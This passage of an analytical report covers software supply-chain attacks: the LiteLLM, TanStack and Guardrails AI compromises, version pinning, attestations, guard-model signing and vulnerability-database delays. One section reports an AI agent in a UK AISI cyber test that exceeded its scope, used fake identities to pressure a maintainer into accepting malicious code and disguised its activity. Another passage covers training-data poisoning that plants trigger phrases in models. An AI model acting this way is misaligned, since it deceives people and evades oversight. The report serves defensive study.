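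A developer who installed LiteLLM at 12:30 and trusted the 40-minute figure would have thought they were safe and kept using stolen passwords. LiteLLM's advice to users is more cautious than its timeline, warning everyone who installed the package before 16:00, by which time the company and PyPI had deleted the malicious files.

The longer exposure also raises the number of downloads. FutureSearch counted 46,996 in the first 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 in total. The number of people affected is smaller, because an automated pipeline may download the same package many times a day.

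### Whom did version pinning protect?

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. It protected several groups on 24 March. Giskard's commercial services used a pinned, clean version of LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its dependencies were pinned. FutureSearch's own code was limited to LiteLLM versions below 1.77.3, so it was safe even on the laptop where the attack came to light. The malware got in through the editor plug-in, which had no such limit.

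These projects were in the minority. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88 per cent) would have accepted a malicious version. Of the other 283, 209 had pinned an exact version and 74 had set an upper limit that happened to exclude the malicious ones.

Installs were less exposed than packages. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs at the time were fetching the latest version. Lock files, in which an application's developers record the exact version and checksum of everything it installs, probably explain much of the gap. A lock file can protect an application even if its packages would accept any version of LiteLLM. It does not protect other people who install a library, because their installer reads the library's stated requirements and not its lock file.

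Giskard could have protected its open-source users by pinning LiteLLM in those requirements, but if two libraries pin different versions of the same package, a developer can't install both in one environment. Library authors therefore usually allow a range of versions and let each application's developers choose one.

Pinning also fails if attackers can change which code the pinned version refers to. Projects that had pinned Trivy's GitHub Action to a version tag received malicious code when the attackers moved the tag. Aqua Security now advises users to pin to the full commit hash, an identifier calculated from the code's contents, which nobody can reassign to different code.

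PyPI recommends adding a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, say, three days. This would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of telnyx, another package attacked in the same campaign, whose malicious versions stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. It would not have helped against event-stream or xz-utils, where the malicious code went unnoticed for weeks. A cooldown also delays security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them, and it depends on somebody else examining new releases in the meantime. The person who did so on 24 March was an engineer whose laptop had installed LiteLLM six minutes after the malicious release.

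### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with isolated steps and signed container images. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 the rebuilt pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone at LiteLLM had committed to a public repository in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM noticed the mistake and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get into LiteLLM's internal tool for running AI agents and take a GitHub token with control over all of the company's repositories.

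Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker ended up with three stolen tokens, and used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. Requiring approval for every release is meant to ensure that a second person looks at it, but it can't do so if one thief holds the credentials for both steps. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000.

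In each of these thefts, the victims had some warning that a credential might be exposed, but at least one credential stayed valid long enough for an attacker to use it. Trivy's team knew about the February theft, LiteLLM could have known from 20 March that its scanner had been compromised, and LiteLLM had found the exposed key in May. PyPI describes a cycle in which credentials stolen from one project give attackers access to the next. The worm that hit more than 170 npm packages in May 2026, with valid attestations, belongs to the same family of attacks.

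### An AI agent presses a maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried the slower route of persuading a maintainer to accept its code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

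AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Across 10 of the runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

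In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, proposed a code change on GitHub, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment.

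AISI's staff were not watching the runs live. The activity began on 25 July, and they noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected traffic through the anonymity network Tor. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

The conditions partly explain the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI was at first unsure how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October 2026, describes replays of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower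 the rate of attacks, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had already scanned around 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI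 cybertesting incident* called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### What is a contributor's reputation worth?

A long record of useful contributions was reasonable evidence of good faith because it took a lot of work to fake. Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz-utils before publishing the back door. AI agents reduce that work because they can write useful patches and correspond under several names at once. One operator could use them to approach many projects in parallel.

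The AISI incident is only weak evidence that such campaigns would succeed, because the agent used new accounts, worked for a few days at most, and failed. A patient operator might do better. An account's age is still somewhat harder to fake than its activity, because nobody can create a five-year-old account today, though an attacker could buy or steal one.

The number of people who support a change is much weaker evidence. Fake accounts probably helped Jia Tan become a maintainer, and Mythos 5 tried the same tactic. Fake accounts can also bury a warning. On 24 March, hundreds of bots flooded a GitHub discussion of the malicious LiteLLM release, and somebody closed the discussion from the owner's account. FutureSearch cites an analysis by Rami McCarthy, who found that 76 per cent of the bot accounts overlapped with a network that had earlier disrupted reports about Trivy. A catalogue editor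 who glanced at the page might have concluded that LiteLLM's maintainers had investigated the complaint and dismissed it.

A maintainer's reputation does not protect users when an attacker steals the maintainer's credentials. Attackers published the malicious LiteLLM releases under the project's name, though its maintainers had done nothing dishonest.

The people who run a catalogue would learn more from checking who can publish a tool and when that last changed. A change of maintainer justifies examining the next few releases, but it is a poor reason to remove the tool, because abandoned projects need volunteers and most people who offer to help presumably mean well.

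### What would a catalogue entry have shown the day before?

The table compares a typical entry with a more detailed one. The typical entry has a description, a link and perhaps the date of the last change. The more detailed one also uses public information about maintainers, dependencies and incidents.

| Case | Day before | Typical entry | More detailed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | 4 October 2018 | Popular and recently updated | New maintainer and new dependency |
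| xz-utils | 23 February 2024 | Active and very widely used | A newer maintainer publishes the releases |
| Trivy | 18 March 2026 | Active scanner from a security company | Incident disclosed on 1 March |
| LiteLLM, first attack | 23 March 2026 | Active and very widely used | Build runs an unpinned copy of Trivy, which attackers compromised on 19 March |
| Giskard | 23 March 2026 | Active testing tool | Accepts new LiteLLM versions automatically |
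| LiteLLM, second attack | 20 October 2026 | Active and very widely used | Rebuilt pipeline and signed images, after a compromise in March |
| Project that Mythos 5 targeted | 24 July 2026 | No sign of an attack | At best, a note that a person reviews each change |

A typical catalogue entry would not have discouraged anyone from using these tools. An entry for event-stream would even have looked better than it had in years, because the attacker's releases came after a long period without any.

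The more detailed entries vary in usefulness. The incident at Trivy and its later compromise were specific, public and recent, and a developer could have responded by pinning a clean version or replacing credentials. The warning about Giskard would have been accurate but too common to help, since 88 per cent of the packages that depended on LiteLLM had the same weakness. In October, the details would have been reassuring overall and would not have included the exposed key that mattered.

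A list of each tool's dependencies would have been most useful just after the attack. A catalogue that checked for incidents every night would have missed the two and a half hours when people could install the malicious LiteLLM. But by the next morning it could have added a warning to Giskard's entry, telling anyone who had installed the open-source packages on 24 March to check their machines and replace any exposed passwords.

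## What do signatures and build records prove about a tool?

Installers accepted the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 because the attackers had uploaded them with the project's own credentials. Hashes, signatures and build records can expose some attacks of this kind. They are evidence of where a file came from, but people often treat them as evidence that it is safe.

### From file hashes to build records

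A file hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If a developer's copy has the same hash that somebody recorded last month, the file hasn't changed since then. But an attacker who can replace a download can usually also replace a hash posted beside it, so it helps to keep a copy of the hash on a separate website, such as a catalogue.

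A digital signature links a file to the holder of a secret key. The publisher uses the key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file, but that person may have stolen the key. Publishers also have to protect their keys for years, and users have to find out which public key belongs to the publisher.

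Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, lets publishers sign files without keeping a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as an email account or an automated workflow on GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The publisher signs the file and discards the key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Users can check which account or workflow signed the file, and maintainers can search the log for signatures they didn't make.

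Trusted publishing applies the same idea to uploads. PyPI offered it before GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced it for npm. A maintainer registers the repository and workflow that may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token, which npm exchanges for permission to publish. The project no longer needs a lasting password that somebody could steal, as happened to LiteLLM. But npm still accepts older publishing tokens unless the maintainers turn them off.

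A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a release. npm creates one automatically when a project uses trusted publishing to release a public package from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab. It doesn't create one for releases from private repositories or from the build service CircleCI. A missing attestation is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it is if the tool's earlier releases all had one.

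The value of an attestation depends on how well the build system protects itself. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard, defines three levels for builds:

- Build L1: a record of the build exists, but it may be easy to forge.
- Build L2: a hosted service runs the build and signs the record.
- Build L3: the service also isolates builds, so that one build can't tamper with another or reach the signing keys.

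The table shows which attacks each check stops, assuming that somebody actually performs the check.

| Check | Attack it stops | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Replacing a file after somebody recorded its hash | A file that was malicious from the start |
| Signature | Replacing a file without access to the publisher's key or account | Theft of the key or account |
| Trusted publishing | Uploading with a stolen long-lived password, if the project has turned passwords off | Malicious code inside the approved workflow |
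| Attestation at Build L2 | An impostor package that claims to come from the real repository | One build tampering with another |
| Attestation at Build L3 | Tampering between builds, or theft of the signing keys by a build | Malicious source code that the project accepted |

None of these checks would have stopped event-stream's new maintainer, who had every right to publish.

### How the May 2026 worm got valid attestations

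TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages without stealing anyone's npm password.

TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the attack to a code change that an outsider had proposed that morning. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built each proposed change to measure its effect on the size of the software. This workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published releases. The attacker's code put malicious files in the cache. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, so a reviewer who opened it later would have seen no changes.

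At 19:15 UTC, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the malware took the identity token from the build machine's memory. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malware used the token to publish to npm directly at 19:20. Another merge had started a second run, and the malware published again at 19:26. The attacker had not modified the publishing workflow, as Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* notes, so an audit of the workflow file would have found nothing new. npm still states in its documentation that these tokens "cannot be extracted or reused".

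The malware stole credentials from machines that installed the packages, then used those credentials to infect other packages the victims maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some published by Mistral, which makes the guard model Shieldstral.

TanStack learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50, because it had no alerts on its own releases. It could not withdraw most of the malicious versions itself, since npm does not let maintainers remove packages that others depend on. People could still install them during the additional hours TanStack spent waiting for npm's staff. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, which made the attack easier to notice.

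The victims included some large companies. According to Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had affected two employees' devices and that some credentials had leaked from its internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had compromised its published software. At Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, the intrusion did not go beyond the company's GitHub environment, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company hired the security firm Mandiant to audit its findings.

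### Were the attestations wrong?

The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations, which several reports described as Build L3. In a reply that month, SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard, argued that the attestations were accurate. They listed the correct repository, workflow and build service because the malware had run inside TanStack's real pipeline. An attestation certifies where and how a release was built, not that the code is harmless.

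SLSA also corrected the build level given for npm's attestations. They meet only Build L2, which does not require isolated builds. A build service that met L3 would have blocked the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack, but L3 does not protect against malicious changes to the source code, which attackers used later that summer.

In some of those attacks, the attestation contained a clue. Attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages from a temporary branch, a side version of the code. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm accepted any workflow with the right filename, whatever branch it was on. The attestations recorded the unusual branch, but nobody checked it.

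Checking the branch would not have been enough to catch the malicious release of keyv, which together with two related packages has more than 500 million downloads a week. Raj (2026) reports that in August somebody added malicious code to keyv's main branch, and the project's usual pipeline published it with a valid attestation. To find the code, a user would have had to follow the attestation to the source and read the latest change. According to Microsoft, attackers had also pushed unauthorised changes in July to branches from which the AsyncAPI project automatically publishes. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten more malicious releases in late August, all with valid provenance.

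Reading the source would not have revealed the TanStack malware, because the merged fixes were harmless and the malware came from the cache. The best clue was that both workflow runs had published packages even though they failed. SLSA acknowledges that standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

An independent rebuild would have caught the TanStack malware. Building the same source code on another machine, without the poisoned cache, would have produced a clean package that differed from the one on npm. This comparison is easiest if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file. A rebuild would not have caught the attack on keyv, because the rebuilt package would contain the same malicious code. For that problem, SLSA has a separate Source Track, which covers how a change entered the repository, including whether it met the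 project's review rules.

GitHub and TanStack have since closed some of the gaps. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing caches they share with others. It also announced that from 2 December 2026 it would block by default the type of trigger that had let the attacker's proposal run in TanStack's repository. *After cyberattacks*, from heise online, reports that TanStack removed that trigger and turned off its caches.

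TanStack had also complained that nobody reviews individual releases under trusted publishing. npm's answer is staged publishing, in which a workflow uploads a release but a maintainer must approve it with two-factor authentication before the public can install it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can approve a release only after a malware scan has finished. If TanStack had allowed its workflow only to stage releases, the stolen token could not have made the malicious versions public. But staging is optional, and it depends on maintainers examining each release rather than approving it out of habit.

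### Publishing under somebody's old name

Trusted publishing only works if npm identifies the right repository. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a flaw that Bloom Security found in this step. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm relied on the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could register the old name, add a workflow with the expected filename, and publish new versions of the package.

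Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total and more than a million a month. They averaged several hundred downloads a month each, so most were probably small. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm recorded the permanent number once a repository had published a version, so the flaw affected only packages whose registered repository had never published one.

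A release published this way would have had a valid attestation listing the attacker's repository. But that repository would have had the maintainer's old name, so a user who had the old name on file would have seen a match.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced the remedy on 2 October. A new trusted publishing arrangement now expires if the project does not use it to publish within 48 hours. The first release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw. GitHub knew about the general problem by April, when GitHub (2026) announced that it was adding permanent numbers to the identities that workflows use to log in to cloud services.

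### Who signs, and who checks?

Even some of the most popular packages don't use trusted publishing. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* covers only the 27 most-downloaded packages on npm, so the share among ordinary packages could be quite different. Commit, which scores packages, also dates trusted publishing on npm to 2023. npm introduced attestations that year and launched trusted publishing two years later, so Commit may have counted packages with attestations instead. Counts of signed models are even harder to find.

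Probably few users verify attestations, though their number is also hard to count because the check runs on their own machines. An ordinary npm installation compares the package's hash with the one in the registry, but checking attestations requires a separate command. The growing use of AI agents may make manual checks rarer still. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells security software, but even a much lower number would be too many for most people to check by hand.

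SLSA accepts that few organisations can verify every attestation for all their dependencies. It suggests that a trusted party verify the attestations once and publish a signed summary for others to check. A catalogue could do this for the tools it lists, but its users would then have to trust its keys and staff.

### What does a signed guard model prove?

Publishers can sign model weights much as they sign packages. A large model usually consists of several files, so a signing tool calculates a hash for each one and signs the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that also hosts SLSA, offers a model-signing library that works with Sigstore. A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed.

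For a guard model, the signature should cover the whole folder, not just the weights. The folder often includes a template that wraps each message in instructions before the guard reads it. An attacker who changed the template could make the guard approve more messages without changing the weights.

The original signature also doesn't cover modified copies. People often republish models in compressed form so that they run on cheaper hardware, and the compressed files have different hashes. A developer who downloads such a copy has to trust whoever made it and test it again, because compression can change the guard's decisions.

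Some weight files can run code as soon as a developer opens them. Python's pickle format, which many older models use, stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Those instructions can call other functions, so a malicious file can run commands on the developer's machine. PyTorch, a common library for running models, has restricted such instructions by default since early 2025. Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by storing the numbers with their names and shapes, without instructions to execute. A model in this format may still come with separate Python files that run if the user allows it.

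A signature on a pickle file can still show that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it. But if the publisher's computer was compromised, the signature will be valid and the file will still be dangerous. Safetensors gives some protection in that case, so a catalogue should list a file's format separately from its signature.

A safe format and a valid signature don't rule out tampering with the training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute added 250 malicious documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This was enough to make the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. A publisher could still have given any of these models a valid signature. Gibberish is easy to plant, and the result doesn't show how many documents it would take to corrupt a guard.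 An attacker's obvious aim would be to make the guard label any message containing a secret phrase as acceptable, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that phrase.

Rebuilding is also much harder for models than for packages. Reproducing a guard model requires its training data, which many publishers don't release, and someone has to pay for the training. Even then, differences in how hardware does the arithmetic can slightly change the weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. If a publisher added hashes of the training data to the attestation, investigators could later confirm which data went into the model, but they would still have to check that data for malicious examples.

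### What should a catalogue record?

Hashes and attestations apply to particular files, so a useful catalogue entry has to identify the version someone examined and include enough detail for developers to compare it with their own copy.

| Field | What to record | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The release number, or the commit for a model on a hub | Developers can tell whether a test result or warning applies to their copy |
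| Hash | The SHA-256 hash of each file, including templates and configuration | Developers can detect a file that somebody replaced later |
| Publisher identity | The account, the repository's name and permanent number, and the usual workflow and branch | A release from an unusual branch, as at Red Hat, or from a reclaimed name stands out |
| Attestation | A link to it, its SLSA level, the source commit, and the date of the last check | Developers can trace the release to its source and see how well the build was protected |

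For a guard model, the entry should also state the weight format and whether the publisher signed the whole folder. A compressed copy made by someone else needs its own entry or a clear note that the original signature does not apply.

A script can collect most of this information, but the editors should verify each attestation before they link to it. They should write "none" if a release has no attestation, because a blank field could also mean that nobody looked.

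## How quickly do vulnerability databases record a bad release?

Developers can use a recorded version number and hash to check whether a warning applies to their copy of a tool, but only after someone publishes the warning where scanning software will find it. For a malicious release of Guardrails AI, an open library of safety checks for language-model applications, publication took between five hours and four weeks, depending on the database.

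### How a flaw becomes a record

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the maintainers, who prepare a fix and request a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each known vulnerability one number, so people know they are discussing the same flaw. The non-profit MITRE runs the list with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign the numbers. They include software companies, security firms and GitHub, which assigns them for open-source projects on its site.

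An authority can reserve a number before it publishes any details, which gives the maintainers time to finish the repair. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), omits reserved numbers, according to its status guide (NVD, 2022). According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), the NVD copies a published record within about an hour, and analysts then add details such as a severity score and the affected product versions, a step NIST calls enrichment. Scanning software needs the version data because it can't reliably match a written description to the software a company has installed.

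Three other databases are organised by package, which suits open-source software better:

- The GitHub Advisory Database contains advisories that maintainers write and GitHub's staff review. Dependabot sends alerts only for reviewed ones.
- The malicious-packages list of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) covers only packages that contain malware. Contributors can add one without waiting for a CVE number.
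- OSV, which Google started, collects records from both of these and from others, including PyPI's own advisory database, and converts them to a common format.

A search on OSV can therefore return several records of the same event, written at different times by different people.

### The attack on Guardrails AI

Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* relays the maintainers' account of how the attack began. Somebody stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories, which exposed the secrets for publishing on PyPI. The attacker uploaded version 0.10.1 at about 18:00 Pacific time on 11 May 2026 (about 01:00 UTC on 12 May). The attack was part of the same campaign as the TanStack worm.

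SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) compares the release with the clean version 0.10.0. The only change was 15 lines that the attacker had added to one file. Whenever a program on Linux imported the library, those lines downloaded a second program from the attacker's website and ran it. A security test that installed the package without importing it would not have detected the download.

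According to the maintainers, researchers identified the malicious release within about two hours. SafeDep reported at about 03:05 UTC that PyPI had quarantined the project. The same campaign hit Mistral's Python library that night, and Mistral (2026) says the library was removed in the hour after 03:00 UTC, which supports this timing. Quarantine can be quick because PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted researchers, and enough of these reports trigger a quarantine automatically. The quarantine covered the whole Guardrails project, so developers couldn't install the clean versions from PyPI either, and the maintainers directed them to GitHub.

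The first database record came from the OpenSSF list. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) gives its publication time as 05:49 UTC on 12 May. But it also shows that the list imported the underlying report at 06:23 and last changed the entry at 07:07, so the public may not have been able to read it until then.

The maintainers published their own advisory quickly. Gurucul dates it to 12 May, and they must have written it before 14:00 Pacific (21:00 UTC) on 13 May, because they warn in it that some access keys will stop working then. GitHub's staff reviewed it almost a week later, at 15:40 UTC on 19 May, according to OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026).

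GitHub reserved a CVE number for the malicious guardrails-ai 0.10.1 release at 06:54 UTC on 13 May. It published the record at 19:35 UTC on 5 June, more than 23 days later (CVE Program, *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)*, 2026). Secrecy can't explain the delay, since the details had been public for weeks. The NVD copied the record 42 minutes after GitHub published it.

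PyPI's advisory database came last. CIRCL's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), a copy kept by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, gives a publication time of 20:17:32 UTC on 5 June. That matches the NVD's time to the second, so it was probably copied from there. The record was last modified at 10:40 UTC on 9 June and may not have been public before then.

### When would a catalogue have warned its users?

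The table shows when a catalogue could have posted a warning if it had checked only one feed, every night at midnight UTC. The upload time is approximate, so the delays could be off by some minutes.

| Feed | Record available (UTC) | Delay after release | Warning after a nightly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI quarantine | By 12 May, 03:05 | About 2 hours | 13 May |
| OpenSSF malware list, through OSV | 12 May, 05:49 to 07:07 | 5 to 6 hours | 13 May |
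| GitHub reviewed advisory | 19 May, 15:40 | 7 days 15 hours | 20 May |
| CVE | 5 June, 19:35 | 24 days 19 hours | 6 June |
| NVD | 5 June, 20:17 | 24 days 19 hours | 6 June |
| PyPI advisory | 5 June, 20:17, or 9 June, 10:40 | 24 days 19 hours, or 28 days 10 hours | 6 or 10 June |

PyPI blocked the release before any database recorded it. As with LiteLLM, a warning could only have told people who had already installed the release to replace their passwords and keys. Thieves used LiteLLM's credentials five days after Trivy's malicious release began collecting them. A catalogue that relied on GitHub's reviewed advisories would have warned a victim like that too late, and one that relied on the NVD would have had no record of the Guardrails AI attack for more than three weeks.

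If the catalogue checked every hour instead of every night, it would pick up the OpenSSF warning between 06:00 and 08:00 UTC on 12 May instead of at midnight. Checking for PyPI's quarantine would give an even earlier warning. PyPI has published each project's status in machine-readable form since 2025, but the status returns to normal once the maintainers have cleaned up, so the catalogue has to keep its own record of any quarantine.

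### What did the records get wrong?

The maintainers' advisory lists anyone who installed version 0.10.1 "on May 11, 2026" as affected, without giving a time zone. The date is correct in California, but in Tokyo the malicious release was available from about 10:00 to 12:05 on 12 May, so a developer there who took the date literally would have thought they were unaffected. The CVE and PyPI records repeat the date.

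The PyPI advisory also lists the wrong versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026) marks every version up to and including 0.10.1 as affected. Its explicit list contains 104 versions, all free of this malware, and omits 0.10.1, probably because PyPI had deleted that release before a program generated the list. Software that uses the range will flag the bad version and every earlier one, while software that uses only the list will miss the bad version. The maintainers had told users to downgrade to 0.10.0, so anyone who followed their advice could then have received a critical alert.

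Other records contain smaller errors:

- The CVE record recommends upgrading to version 0.10.2. The GitHub advisory still stated on 9 June that no repaired version existed, as CIRCL's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) shows.
- One of two entries about the attack in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* blames a compromised npm account and advises clearing the npm cache, although this is a Python package. It also dates the attack to 19 May.
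- CISA added a field to the CVE record that gives exploitation as "none". For an accidental flaw, this means there is no evidence that anyone has used it. It makes little sense for a release that an attacker built to steal credentials.

The maintainers also reported seeing no requests from the malicious version to their own infrastructure. This is weak reassurance, because the malware contacted the attacker's servers.

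Version errors are an old problem. *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (Dong et al., 2019) compared the NVD's product and version data with CVE summaries and outside reports for 78,296 vulnerabilities. Only about 60 per cent of the texts matched the NVD's entry exactly. Some NVD entries listed too many versions, which causes false alarms, and others listed too few, which leaves users exposed. The study predates OSV, whose format was designed to make versions easier to match, but the Guardrails record shows that entries in a precise format can still be wrong.

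The publication times in CVE records can also be wrong. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that the errors come from an old system that MITRE plans to retire in 2027. GitHub, not MITRE, issued the Guardrails record, so this fault probably doesn't affect the times above. It would affect a study that measured the delay across thousands of CVE records without separating out MITRE's own.

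### The NVD's backlog

The NVD has had a large backlog of unenriched records since early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. But submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier.

On 15 April 2026, NIST therefore stopped trying to enrich every NVD record. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, it now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. The rest still appear in the NVD, labelled "Not Scheduled". NIST also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into that category. It no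 longer routinely adds its own severity score if the numbering authority has supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it will do so if resources allow.

A small guard library will often fall outside all three groups. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November. At that rate the year's total will be about 113,000. If NIST enriches as many records as it did in 2025, it will cover about 37 per cent of that total. It may enrich more, because NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) describes work on AI agents that help with enrichment.

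More staff or better software would not remove the problem entirely. In *VDB Woes*, a practitioner's account of running vulnerability databases, Jericho (2026) says the two biggest hurdles are that analysis takes time and that the work never ends. Users also keep asking for more detail, faster and with fewer mistakes.

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract to run the CVE list would expire the next day. For a day, security teams around the world faced the possible loss of the numbers that nearly all their tools use to identify a flaw. CISA extended the contract by 11 months on 16 April, and numbering continued without a break. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that CISA published a framework in September 2026 for improving CVE data.

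### Have other databases filled the gap?

Some people in security argue that the NVD's troubles matter less than they would have ten years ago, because the work is now spread over many organisations. The Guardrails case gives this argument a good deal of support. The OpenSSF list was more than 24 days ahead of the CVE record. GitHub supplied a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, so nobody had to wait for NIST's. Europe also has its own alternatives. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened a public vulnerability database in May 2025, as a 2022 EU directive required, and CIRCL runs a system that lets organisations issue vulnerability numbers without going through MITRE.

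An earlier flaw in the same library shows the distributed system working well for ordinary vulnerabilities. Some versions of Guardrails AI could run Python code hidden in an XML file. The security company HiddenLayer, itself a numbering authority, issued the CVE, and OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) dates its publication to 15:02 UTC on 18 September 2024. OSV's *Guardrails has an arbitrary code execution vulnerability* (2024) shows that GitHub's advisory followed within half an hour. PyPI's database was again slow, and its record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432*, has a number from 2026, at least 15 months after the others.

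However, several databases don't amount to several independent checks. The CVE, NVD and PyPI records of the 2026 attack all contain the misspelling "Aany user", so their agreement shows only that they share a source. Corrections are copied less reliably than the original text, which is why the GitHub advisory still listed version 0.10.2 as nonexistent after the CVE record had recommended it. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), a later copy of the NVD's data, lists 0.10.1 as the only affected version. So the NVD, though slow and centralised, ended up with better version data than PyPI's specialised database.

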